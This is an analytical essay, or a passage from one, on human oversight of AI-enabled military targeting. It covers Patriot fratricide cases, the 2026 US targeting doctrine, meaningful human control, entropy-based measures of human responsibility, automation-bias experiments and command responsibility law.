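On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the software had reported a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" as a preparation, but the battery was in automatic mode, so readying them made them fire. The crew could have prevented the launch but did not realise that they were causing it. The Department of Defense's current directive on such weapons, *Autonomy in weapon systems*, requires an interface that clearly shows which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform.

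In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot system operated largely automatically and that its crews had learned to trust the software. This approach suits a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles, while the coalition flew some 41,000 sorties. With dozens of Patriot batteries in operation, there were potentially millions of chances for a friendly aircraft to be misidentified as a threat, so even a very low error rate was likely to result in deaths. The task force recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

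ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) claims that "human on the loop" oversight collapses under realistic conditions, partly because people have little time to decide and partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The Patriot cases support this for weapons that leave a crew about a minute. They are weaker evidence about a drone that circles for half an hour before attacking, where a supervisor may have time to look at the target and call the drone back. Researchers have used experiments to study the separate question of how often people actually overrule a machine.

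### The 2026 American doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, which it has not released. Bloomberg obtained the document and reported on it in June. According to a summary of Bloomberg's report in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), a human operator initiates each action under current procedures, whereas the new text envisages AI starting some steps of the process under human supervision. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026) quotes the central phrase, "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

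Wondrasek takes this to mean that commanders will monitor strikes that AI starts, but the quoted words do not specify strikes. An "action" could be launching a missile, or it could be sending a surveillance drone to look at a site, which would leave people time to correct a mistake. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously, and that military leaders keep control of every engagement. That statement describes the tools in use, while the doctrine is partly about future ones. Until the Pentagon publishes the doctrine's text, outsiders cannot tell which steps a person would still have to start.

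In February 2024 the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Craig Martell, said he no longer thought it possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision, according to The Washington Times (2024). Craig Douglas Albert, in a War on the Rocks essay that Wondrasek summarises, describes useful work for a human monitor, such as noticing that civilians have suddenly surrounded a target. But he argues that oversight means little when people mechanically approve recommendations under time pressure. The doctrine warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". That warning will help only if commanders assign enough monitors and give them time to intervene.

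Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). They were probably speaking at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), whose witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two research institutes and a university ethics centre. Annett and Giordano also reject final approval as a sufficient safeguard, though this view might be expected more from campaigners against autonomous weapons. They want AI to be used widely, and the Pentagon's National Defense University lists their article among its publications.

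A bipartisan bill would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Because the bill says "or", a supervisor with a veto might be enough. For five years, commanders would also have to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI. This requirement is stronger because someone has to check the target, but the outdated database entry for the Minab school would apparently have counted as such a source. The bill exempts missile defence, the kind of system that shot down the Tornado and the F/A-18. The exemption is understandable, since a crew facing a real missile may have no time to verify anything, but it makes safety depend on choices people make before the missile appears.

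### Meaningful human control

Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British campaign group, coined the phrase "meaningful human control" when he called on the British government to regulate autonomous weapons. He wanted such control over "individual attacks". He included the word "meaningful" because someone can press the firing button without understanding the target or the machine. But Wood points out that the group said little about what would make control meaningful.

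Governments have mostly preferred other wording. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and British policy requires "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army publication. The UN expert group on autonomous weapons now uses "context-appropriate human judgment and control", probably because some states found the older phrase too political. None of these phrases specifies how much judgment, oversight or control is appropriate.

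Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave a more exact account in 2018, with two conditions they call tracking and tracing. Tracking requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, including plain facts such as whether an object is a tank. Tracing requires that the system's behaviour be traceable to at least one person with a proper moral understanding of what it does.

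The harbour system fails the tracking condition. The best reason not to attack was that the building had become a clinic, but a new sign identifying it as one would not have changed the building's score. The system may also fail the tracing condition, because the developer knew that the screen hid the age of each record but may not have known how commanders would use the list. The commander understood what a strike would do but did not know that the dates were missing.

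Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded that autonomous weapons would fail the tracking condition because they cannot follow the reasoning that international law requires or adapt to every morally relevant feature of their surroundings. Wood thinks this asks too much of a machine. He controls the temperature of his office by setting the thermostat, even though the thermostat cannot respond to the fact that a visiting colleague could fall ill in a cold room. If he forgets to turn up the heating before the visit, the fault is his. Likewise, someone who fires a rifle blindly into the air controls the rifle but is using it recklessly. Wood adds that the law of war does not require weapons to weigh reasons, which is the job of the people who use them.

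Wood is right that the owner of the thermostat answers for forgetting a colleague's visit he knew about. Wood says this holds even if the owner can change the setting only early in the morning. But if the colleague decides at noon to drop in, the owner has a reason to raise the temperature and no way to do it, and he is to blame only if he should have expected visitors. The user of an off-the-loop weapon is in the same position. The user controls the decision to launch and the risk it creates, and can answer for both, but cannot respond to anything that happens afterwards.

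### Setting limits beforehand

Some campaigners conclude that a human must control each attack as it happens. Wood calls this a ban in disguise, because it would prohibit every off-the-loop weapon, including defences that shoot down incoming missiles faster than a person could react. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) reaffirms the organisation's concern about removing meaningful human control. In 2016 the organisation openly called for a ban as the only effective guarantee of such control. The two sides disagree about whether people can have enough control without being present at the attack.

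Wood argues that users can change the outcome by limiting what the weapon can do. They can give it a single grenade, which cannot bring down a large building, or program it to switch itself off after an hour. They also choose the area, the time of day and the type of target. Wood describes an anti-tank weapon whose sensors can distinguish tanks from cars but not from heavy farm machinery. Its user could keep it away from farmland, or launch it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out but enemy tanks may be.

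A hypothetical example shows how much such limits can reduce the risk. Suppose that farm machines cross each square kilometre at an average rate of one every ten hours. A weapon that searches 50 square kilometres for two hours will encounter about ten machines. If its user restricts it to 10 square kilometres and half an hour, it will encounter an average of one machine in every two missions. If night-time traffic is a tenth as heavy, the average at night falls to one in every 20 missions. If the traffic figures are right, the user can work this out before launch and decide whether the risk is acceptable.

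Wood's argument assumes that the people who use the weapon act in good faith and know its limitations, that the software does not keep learning during the mission, and that the limits on the weapon hold. He states most of these assumptions. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous. A policy is a less reliable limit than a small fuel tank, which restricts a drone whatever its orders are, because people can change or ignore the policy.

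Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes a procedure for making these decisions early. She models it on the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they want in case they become unable to decide. Before an operation, commanders and experts would write an "advance control directive" that specifies what an autonomous system may do. They would first work with the system in trials and simulations. They could slow down a fast system, such as a cyber defence, to examine each decision, and speed up a weeks-long undersea patrol that might otherwise bore them. Annett and Giordano likewise want developers to build a commander's intent into the software, so that it guides the automated steps that come before a strike.

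Preparation of this kind gives people time to think, which neither the Patriot crews nor the officers who described Lavender had. The medical comparison is imperfect, though, because patients who write a directive risk their own lives, while a commander who signs one largely risks other people's, including those of civilians in the area who have not agreed to it. A patient's family can also tell the doctors that circumstances have changed, but nobody can do this with an off-the-loop weapon after launch.

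A directive could require the system to stop whenever conditions differ from those in the tests, but the software would have to detect the difference. ARI says that machine-learning models can perform worse without warning in unfamiliar conditions, and that neither operators nor current systems can reliably identify the failure as it happens. That is a strong reason to keep the area small and the mission short, because those limits still work when the software is wrong about its surroundings.

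## Measuring how much of a decision the human makes

If a commander approves everything the software recommends, the same strikes would happen without the commander. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) try to quantify how much such a person contributes. They define the human's causal share as the part of the outcome that someone who knows what the machine has done still could not predict. They offer it as a measure of meaningful human control, which they assume requires at least some causal responsibility.

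### Entropy and the human share

The measure relies on entropy, a quantity from information theory that expresses how hard an outcome is to predict. An outcome with probability p has a "surprise" of log₂(1/p), counted in bits. Entropy is the average surprise, so each outcome counts in proportion to how often it happens:

H(Z) = Σ p(z) × log₂(1/p(z))

Each side of a fair coin has a surprise of 1 bit, so the entropy of a toss, which is its average surprise, is also 1 bit. A certain outcome has an entropy of 0. An outcome that happens 1% of the time has a surprise of 6.64 bits but adds 0.066 bits to the average because it is rare. The other outcome, at 99%, adds 0.014 bits, so the entropy is about 0.08 bits.

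Let Y be the machine's recommendation and Z what actually happens, attack or no attack. H(Z|Y) is the entropy left in Z for someone who knows Y, averaged over the possible recommendations. The human share is

H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

The share is 0 if the recommendation settles the outcome and 1 if it gives no clue to it. Anyone with a log of recommendations and decisions can calculate it, because H(Z|Y) equals the joint entropy H(Z,Y) minus H(Y). (A later paper by the same engineers misprints this step and subtracts the wrong term.)

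Suppose a machine recommends attacking half of the sites it examines. If the human always follows the recommendation, the human's share of the decision is 0. Suppose instead that the human rejects 1% of the attacks the machine recommends and orders 1% of those it advises against. Knowing the recommendation then leaves 0.08 bits of uncertainty about whether a site will be attacked. Half of all sites are still attacked, so H(Z) is 1 bit and the share is 0.08. If the human overrides 10% of each kind of recommendation, the share is 0.47.

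The share therefore differs from the percentage of decisions the human changed. It rises quickly as that percentage rises from zero, because rare departures from the machine's advice are surprising. It also depends on what the human is allowed to do. Many reviewers can reject a recommended target but cannot add one. If such a reviewer rejects 10% of the recommended attacks, the share is only about 0.24, because the outcome is certain whenever the machine advises against attacking.

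### What the model predicts for a weapon

Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a hypothetical weapon that detects objects, classifies each as a target or not, and leaves the final decision to an operator. The machine and the operator observe different properties of each object, such as its electromagnetic signature and its appearance. Sensitivity is how well each can tell targets from other objects. The operator knows the machine's sensitivity and weighs its classifications accordingly.

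In the example, a fifth of the objects are targets. The operator's share drops below 20% once the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and is close to zero when the machine is three times as sensitive. The share is between 40% and 60% if the two are equally good, and between 60% and 80% if they are equally poor, because the machine's advice is then hardly worth following.

The engineers conclude that demands to keep a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile", because a rational operator will follow a much better machine nearly every time, whoever officially decides. Their model gives an operator who must approve each attack the same share of the decision as one who can only veto it, but only because it leaves out time. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had about a minute, and if an operator with only a veto runs out of time, the attack goes ahead.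 The model also assumes that the operator has an independent source of information and uses it perfectly, but someone reading files drawn from the machine's own database has no such source.

### The predicted, the measured and the felt share

People do not always weigh advice as they should under the model. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested 60 students in a simulated factory. Each student saw rectangles of varying height and had to accept the short ones as intact and reject the long ones as defective. The heights of intact and defective items overlapped, so no one could be right every time. A red or green light showed how a classification system had judged each item. The task was harder for half of the students, and every student worked with both a good system and a poor one.

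| Student's accuracy alone | System's accuracy alone | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt share (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 69% | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 69% | 87% | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 87% | 69% | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 87% | 87% | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The accuracy figures are what each could achieve alone with the best decision threshold. The felt share is the average of three ratings the students gave of their own contribution.

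The model predicted most of the results fairly well, but failed for students who had a hard task and a good system. They should have relied almost entirely on the light, but their measured share of the decision was 46%. They overestimated their own ability, and their larger share made their decisions worse than if they had ignored the rectangles and followed the light.

The students judged their contribution quite accurately, and their ratings rose and fell with the measured share. But their opinion of how good the system was influenced the ratings most. They learned after every item whether they had been right, which helped them judge both the system and themselves. Staff who approve strikes may wait months for such feedback or never get it.

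A badly matched system can also raise the human share. For students with the hard task, Douer and Meyer calculated that the predicted human share with the good system would rise from 12% to 73% if its designers set it to catch almost every defect, which would also make it flag 65% of intact items instead of 13%. A military whose only goal was a high human share could achieve it by buying software that its staff had to keep correcting.

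### Why a small share need not mean small blame

In this example, a machine assesses 1,000 sites and recommends attacking 500. It makes ten mistakes: five sites it wrongly recommends attacking and five it wrongly leaves out. The table compares five reviewers who can change any recommendation.

| Reviewer | Human share | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 10 |
| Finds and corrects all ten mistakes | 0.08 | 0 |
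| Changes 1% of recommendations at random | 0.08 | about 20 |
| Tosses a coin for each site | 1 | about 500 |
| Always does the opposite | 0 | 990 |

Entropy measures how predictable a reviewer's decisions are, and decisions can be unpredictable for bad reasons. A reviewer who corrects every mistake gets the same score as one who makes random changes and doubles the number of mistakes. A reviewer who tosses a coin gets the highest possible score. One who always reverses the recommendation scores 0, because anyone who knows the recommendation can predict the decision.

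The formula also gives the machine credit for everything on which it and the human agree. A reviewer who studies each file for half an hour and agrees with the machine every time contributes nothing by this measure. If the formula were used to calculate the machine's share in the imagined weapon instead, the result would be zero, because the operator has the last word and knowing the operator's choice is enough to know the outcome.

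Douer and Meyer worry that operators will face legal liability and blame themselves for outcomes they barely influenced. Such operators are sometimes called "moral crumple zones" because they take the blame when a system fails, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. The worry is justified when an operator sees only the machine's output and could not have done better by trying harder. But reviewers can also reduce their share of a decision to zero by not reading the files, and if blame shrank with that share, their neglect would excuse them. A job can also be important even if the person doing it rarely changes the outcome, as with a lifeguard who rescues one swimmer in 10,000.

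Comparing the predicted share with the measured one helps distinguish these cases. Suppose the model predicts a share of 47% for a competent reviewer with independent information, but the share measured from the logs is 2%. Then either the reviewer did not use that information, or someone set a pace that made using it impossible. If the predicted share is also 2%, the people who designed the job are the ones to question.

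The share is an average over many decisions, so it cannot show who was responsible for a particular strike. Douer and Meyer describe an older measure for single events. A person's score is 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of changes, mainly to other people's actions, that would have made that person's action decisive. If each of the five people in the harbour case could have saved the clinic by acting alone, N is 0 for each and all five score 1. The measure does not divide a fixed amount of causal responsibility among the people involved, so adding more people does not necessarily lower each person's score.

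### How readily people follow wrong advice

To test whether people reject wrong advice and follow right advice, experimenters have to know which advice is wrong. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide from partly hidden features whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. An AI system or a human analyst then usually gave advice, which was right or wrong at random, and the person could change their answer.

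In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people changed about 23% of their answers. Those with the least background in AI had a 20% probability of switching after advice from an AI system. The probability rose to a peak of 25% for people with somewhat more background, then fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn concluded that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI. But changing an answer is a mistake only when the advice is wrong, so these figures include sensible corrections as well as misplaced trust.

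*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with more vivid stakes. In a simulated drone mission, participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked as showing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark. Participants had to recall the mark, hear a robot's opinion, answer again and decide whether to fire a missile. The experimenters reminded them that mistakes could kill children. The robot warned that it was fallible, and its advice was random.

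| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Reversed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Reversed their decision on whether to kill | 62% | 67% |
| Accuracy before the robot spoke | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy after it disagreed | 54% | 41% |

The participants behaved more reasonably than the figures suggest. People in the online group rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Someone who is right 72% of the time, and believes that an independent adviser is right 80% of the time, should expect the adviser to be right in about 61% of their disagreements. The participants' mistake was believing that the robot was competent, and they never learned whether any of their answers were correct. They were also more likely to keep answers they felt sure about.

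The experiment also shows that the entropy measure reveals little about deference. The laboratory participants' final identifications matched the robot's advice about 79% of the time, including trials in which the robot agreed with them. If they departed from the advice equally often in each direction, their share of the decision was 0.75. By that measure they made most of each decision themselves, even though random advice had greatly reduced their accuracy.

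### Cadets compared with civilians

Horowitz and Kahn argued that members of the public could stand in for the relatively junior personnel who identify aircraft, because they saw no reason to expect a difference. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) later tested this in *What is Human in Judgment?*, giving the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had some university education.

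Across all the easier trials, including those in which the AI was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0%. When the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as thoroughly tested as when they described it as still in training. The civilian comparison group hardly reacted to that information.

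Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training, which includes work with AI, may explain the result, but they did not test this, and the two groups also differed in other ways. West Point selects its students, and the cadets were much better at the task from the start. During practice, they identified 77% of aircraft correctly, while the civilians identified 52%, barely better than chance. The civilians also took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

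A force needs to accept good advice as well as resist bad advice. Kahn and colleagues cite the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output. In their experiment, cadets and civilians both seemed to reject correct advice in about 45% of trials. However, the number of trials suggests that this figure includes people who had nothing to change because their first answer already matched the advice. If so, the figure is a poor measure of how often people rejected correct advice when their first answer was wrong.

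The experiment also did not capture the type of error that led to the destruction of the school in Minab. Participants formed their own opinion before they received the AI's answer, whereas staff who reviewed the Minab target started with a record that already labelled it as military. The experimenters counted a failure only when someone abandoned a correct answer, so if a cadet first mistook a friendly aircraft for a hostile one and the AI gave the same wrong answer, they recorded no automation bias.

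### What volunteers can show about trained staff

Experiments with students and online volunteers show that people can abandon correct judgments because a machine disagrees, even when they believe that lives depend on the answer, but not how often targeting officers do so. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military target identification and call for studies of people with relevant expertise. The West Point results suggest that rates measured in the public may overestimate how often future officers abandon correct judgments, at least on a short and simple task.

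The rate could be higher or lower in a headquarters. An experienced analyst knows what a naval base looks like and can ask a colleague. But the analyst also works long shifts, may have a superior waiting, and sees months of mostly correct recommendations, which a 12-minute survey cannot reproduce. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

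How much people rely on software also depends on how certain they are of their own judgment. In 2024, researchers in Canberra ran simulations in which participants decided whether to shoot, with or without software that interprets images. According to *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts*, the software made little difference in simple situations where people trusted their own eyes. Similarly, Holbrook and colleagues found that the participants who gave way to the robot had been less confident. A commander looking at a list of coordinates has little direct view of the situation to rely on.

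Asking staff whether they defer to machines is not enough, because people often fail to notice what influences them. Shoppers whose choice of stockings was affected by the stockings' position, for example, never mentioned position as a reason. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of American military cadets who spent three months with a robot adviser, no participant reported blindly following its advice on moral dilemmas, and several said they did not trust a computer's morals. The robot may still have influenced them in ways they didn't notice. An armed force could learn more by planting known errors in exercises and counting how many its reviewers catch.

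Even unbiased reviewers can approve bad recommendations. Kahn and colleagues point out that standard procedures may call for staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, and that senior officers are then at fault. Commanders also decide how certain a recommendation must be before staff may act on it. Citing later Washington Post reporting on Israel's Lavender system, Kahn and colleagues write that the account that operators had only seconds to decide was probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted.

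### Who feels responsible

People who feel that a decision is not theirs may check it less carefully. Psychologists study this by asking people how responsible they feel, and by measuring their "sense of agency", the feeling of causing something through one's own voluntary action. The usual indirect method relies on the fact that the time between an action and its effect seems shorter to people who acted voluntarily. Participants press a key, hear a tone and estimate the interval, which gives them less opportunity to make themselves look good than a direct question about responsibility does. A 2012 flight-simulator study by Bruno Berberian and colleagues found that the sense of agency fell as automation increased.

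Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023), in *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, adapted the method for 31 Belgian officer cadets acting as drone operators. On a simulated radar screen, a white square marked an enemy and grey squares marked groups of friendly soldiers. If the cadets left an enemy alone, five friendly soldiers would die, but an attack might kill friendly soldiers nearby. The cadets worked without help, then with a system that supplied information or one that recommended a decision, and rated how responsible they felt on a scale from −100 to 100. The average rating fell from 84 without help to 72 with information and 59 with a recommendation.

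The cadets did not attack significantly more or less often when their ratings were lower, and the indirect measure did not change with the level of help. Salatino and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, then gave cadets an aggressive AI adviser, a cautious one or none. This time the advice influenced decisions in the morally difficult cases, and the cadets again reported less responsibility with either adviser than with none.

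The indirect measure gave less consistent results. In morally difficult trials, the sense of agency was weaker in the pilot study but stronger in the 2025 study. A programming flaw may have distorted the pilot result. *Working with an online artificial partner* (2025) reports that people who worked with an artificial partner had a stronger sense of agency by the indirect measure but reported a weaker one. The drop in how much responsibility people say they feel is therefore better established than any change in their underlying sense of agency.

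Cadets who report less responsibility may be right about their causal share, as Douer and Meyer's students mostly were, because a recommendation reduces what the person deciding contributes. The danger is that cadets mistake a smaller contribution for a smaller duty to check, though the pilot study gives no direct evidence that they did.

Orders can have a similar effect without any machine. *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022) summarises research showing that splitting an operation among people along a chain of command can spread responsibility between them and make harmful acts easier. *Only giving orders?* (2018) suggests that commanders may feel responsible even if their subordinates do not, or that neither may, since the commander does not carry out the act and the subordinate does not choose it. An earlier experiment by Roland Pfister and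 colleagues fits the second possibility. When one person's action led another to act, the indirect measure showed no sense of agency over the final result in either of them. Targeting software adds another apparent decision-maker to the chain, so an officer who forwards its recommendation may feel that they neither chose the target nor attacked it.

Refusing an order may also feel different to soldiers. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* (2025) compared officer cadets with civilians who disobeyed orders, including orders to harm someone. By the indirect measure, the cadets had a weaker sense of agency than the civilians when they disobeyed, even when disobeying helped another person. That measure has been inconsistent, so the result is only suggestive, but it raises the possibility that an officer who withholds a target a superior wants struck will feel less agency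 over that refusal than a civilian would.

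## Authority and the law on commanders

The intelligence officer in the harbour case could have kept the clinic off the commander's list by not forwarding its file. Authority concerns whether the officer was allowed to do that. Different people can hold the rights to order an attack, refuse it, delay it or stop it. In most armies the commander orders the strike, and a legal adviser can object but cannot forbid it. A missile crew may have the right to halt a launch because of a fault in the missile, but not because a crew member doubts the target.

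### How commanders delegate

No commander can make every decision, so commanders delegate some decisions to subordinates, within limits. According to the US Army lawyer Matthew Miller, in *Command Responsibility* (2021), common limits restrict the area and time of an operation, prohibit attacks on certain places, and require higher-level approval for strikes that raise serious concerns about civilian harm.

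Such a rule applied during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In July of that year, Michael Gordon reported in The New York Times that commanders had needed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval for any airstrike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. They proposed more than 50 such strikes, and he approved them all. The rule apparently blocked no strikes, but it made one identifiable person answerable for each of them.

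A rule like this works only if the estimate of harm is correct. Staff who believed the harbour building was a communications post would have expected few civilian deaths, so the decision would have stayed at a low level. A false record can therefore leave the decision to someone more junior, as well as mislead them. A rule that sent every target with an old record to a senior officer would have covered the harbour building, and probably the Minab school too.

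Software complicates delegation because some of its settings are decisions about risk. If the developer sets the system to list every site that scores above 0.8 instead of 0.95, commanders will see more real targets, but also more clinics wrongly listed as targets. Chris Jenks points out in his article for the Lieber Institute that engineers build such tolerances for risk into a system before it reaches the commander, who might have chosen differently. The harbour developer's choices partly determined how much danger to civilians was acceptable, though nobody had given the developer the right to decide that.

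A subordinate who receives authority from a commander also takes on a duty, and can be questioned about it afterwards. When software takes over part of a decision, nobody takes on that duty. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues that AI does not fundamentally change the moral rules that govern force, because artillery and strategic bombing had already distanced people from the harm they caused. That comparison is right about distance, but it does not cover the loss of duty.

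### Responsibility without authority

David Woods, in *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), described a "responsibility/authority double-bind". He imagined a computer system that works out a solution and presents it to a person, who can only accept or reject it. The person is responsible for the outcome and has, in principle, the authority to overrule the machine. But a person who would face severe consequences for overruling it wrongly may accept whatever it recommends. Another may find reasons to distrust the machine and reject everything. Neither judges the solutions on their merits. Woods contrasted this with referring a problem to a human specialist, who generally takes over both the responsibility and the authority.

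Woods was writing about the expert systems of the 1980s, and his example was hypothetical, although he cites earlier studies that had observed the double bind with simpler decision aids. A calculation shows how it could affect someone who reviews targets. Let p be the reviewer's estimate of the probability that a recommended target is wrong. Rejecting a correct recommendation brings an amount of blame A, and approving a wrong one brings an amount B. A reviewer who only wants to avoid blame will reject the target if

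p × B > (1 − p) × A, or p > A / (A + B)

If both mistakes bring equal blame, the reviewer rejects any target that is more likely wrong than right. If superiors instead treat a missed rocket launcher as the reviewer's personal failure and excuse a mistaken strike as the system's error, so that A is nine times B, the reviewer will reject a target only when more than 90% sure that the system is wrong. The reviewer still has the formal right to refuse, but will be too afraid of blame to use it in nearly every case where it matters. For reviewers to reject targets when they see a 10% chance of error, their superiors would have to reverse the ratio and blame them nine times as much for a mistaken strike as for a missed launcher.

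Strict procedures can trap people in the same way. Managers at one nuclear power plant ordered workers to follow every written procedure to the letter, although the procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradictory. Workers were at fault whether they departed from a procedure or followed one that turned out to be inadequate. They coped by quietly doing what they thought the managers wanted instead of following the procedures.

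As a remedy, Woods proposes that the machine give the person evidence for their own decision instead of a finished solution. The harbour system could have shown the officer which signals it had detected and when an analyst had last confirmed the building's use, rather than ranking the building fourth out of sixty.

Frank Flemisch's engineering group, working on highly automated vehicles, proposed a design rule that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. Ability, which people need in order to exercise control, includes perceiving the situation and choosing a suitable action, with the time and tools to carry it out. Authority is the permission they need to exercise that control. *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, a later paper by Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, relates these concepts to meaningful human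 control and accountability.

In the harbour case, the rule suggests a different change for each person. The intelligence officer had the authority to hold back a file but needed to see the date of the record. The legal adviser could have asked for the date but needed the right to suspend the strike until somebody supplied it. If the army will not make these changes, it should expect less of both people. But the rule should not excuse people who give up authority they had, such as an operator who switches a weapon to automatic mode.

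### Moral crumple zones

When an organisation breaks this rule, the person nearest to the accident may take the blame for everyone else's failures. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for someone in this position. She took the name from the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver, but points out that a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the operator's expense.

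One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of a reactor's cooling system. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level, and the readings available to the operators suggested there was too much water, so they switched off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted.

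Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish accepts that the operators made it worse, but other people had designed the control room, and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with the pipe. Those people had more control over the conditions of the accident than the operators did, yet newspapers left them out of the headlines.

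Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided that the company was not criminally liable. But the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency, pleaded guilty to endangerment. Elish chose famous accidents, so her cases cannot show how often operators take undue blame, and an operator who does can still be partly at fault. Bo (2025), in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, finds a similar pattern in studies of aviation, where pilots remained the focus of responsibility as automated systems took over more of the flying. She asks whether courts will also focus on the operators of AI targeting systems.

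No authority has publicly blamed anyone by name for the Minab strike. On 13 July 2026, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its probe into the strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026). If the staff who relied on Maven could not hold back a target without a superior's permission, blaming them alone would make them what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where people take the blame for an outcome they had little control over.

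### Ninety seconds on a partner's system

Authority is harder to establish when an officer uses another country's software. An article in The Cove describes a hypothetical case in which an ally's AI system recommends that an Australian commander strike one of seven targets, with a confidence score of 0.94. The ally's intelligence staff, none of whom the commander has met, have studied the target's movements for sixteen hours. The commander has 90 seconds to decide, and the Australian legal officer has 30 seconds to give advice.

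No procedure covers the situation, so the commander invents one. The commander asks the legal officer, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?", then asks the ally's intelligence staff a question and approves the strike. The strike goes as planned, but the commander thinks about it for the next six months.

Australian law binds an Australian officer, whoever built the software. Australia and the United States share many legal obligations, but only Australia has joined the International Criminal Court and ratified Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains many of the rules on targeting. An Australian commander using an American system could therefore be tried by a court that the United States does not recognise.

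According to the article, Australian commanders deployed with allies work to whatever standard the ally has built into the targeting tool, because published Australian doctrine does not yet supply one. The commanders therefore have to answer for relying on the ally's decision about what counts as adequate evidence. Nobody can find out in 90 seconds how the ally tested the software or what level of civilian risk it accepts. Australian officials could find this out before deployment, and refuse to let their officers use the tool if the ally won't tell them.

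The article ends by reminding officers, "You can say no." The commander in this scenario has real power to refuse, since nothing happens without the commander's approval. But refusing could let an enemy who threatens allied troops escape, and the commander would have to explain that to the ally. Officers will probably refuse only if their superiors accept that some refusals will turn out to be mistaken. Superiors should also examine strikes that go well, because an army that investigates only disasters would not learn when an officer had to improvise in a successful strike. The article calls its commander lucky that the improvised procedure was the right one.

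### Command responsibility, element by element

Criminal courts have had to decide how much authority commanders must have to be punished for what others did. Under the rule of command responsibility, commanders are liable for crimes by their forces that they should have prevented or punished. A commander who orders a massacre is directly guilty of it, so the rule matters mainly for commanders who let crimes happen.

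Two articles of Additional Protocol I set out the basic duties. Article 87 requires commanders to prevent violations, make sure their troops know the rules, report violations, and start disciplinary or criminal proceedings where appropriate. Under Article 86, a subordinate's violation does not absolve superiors if they knew, or had information that should have enabled them to conclude, that it was happening or about to happen, and they did not take all feasible measures within their power. Miller notes that the United States supports many of the protocol's provisions because it considers them customary law or long-standing American practice.

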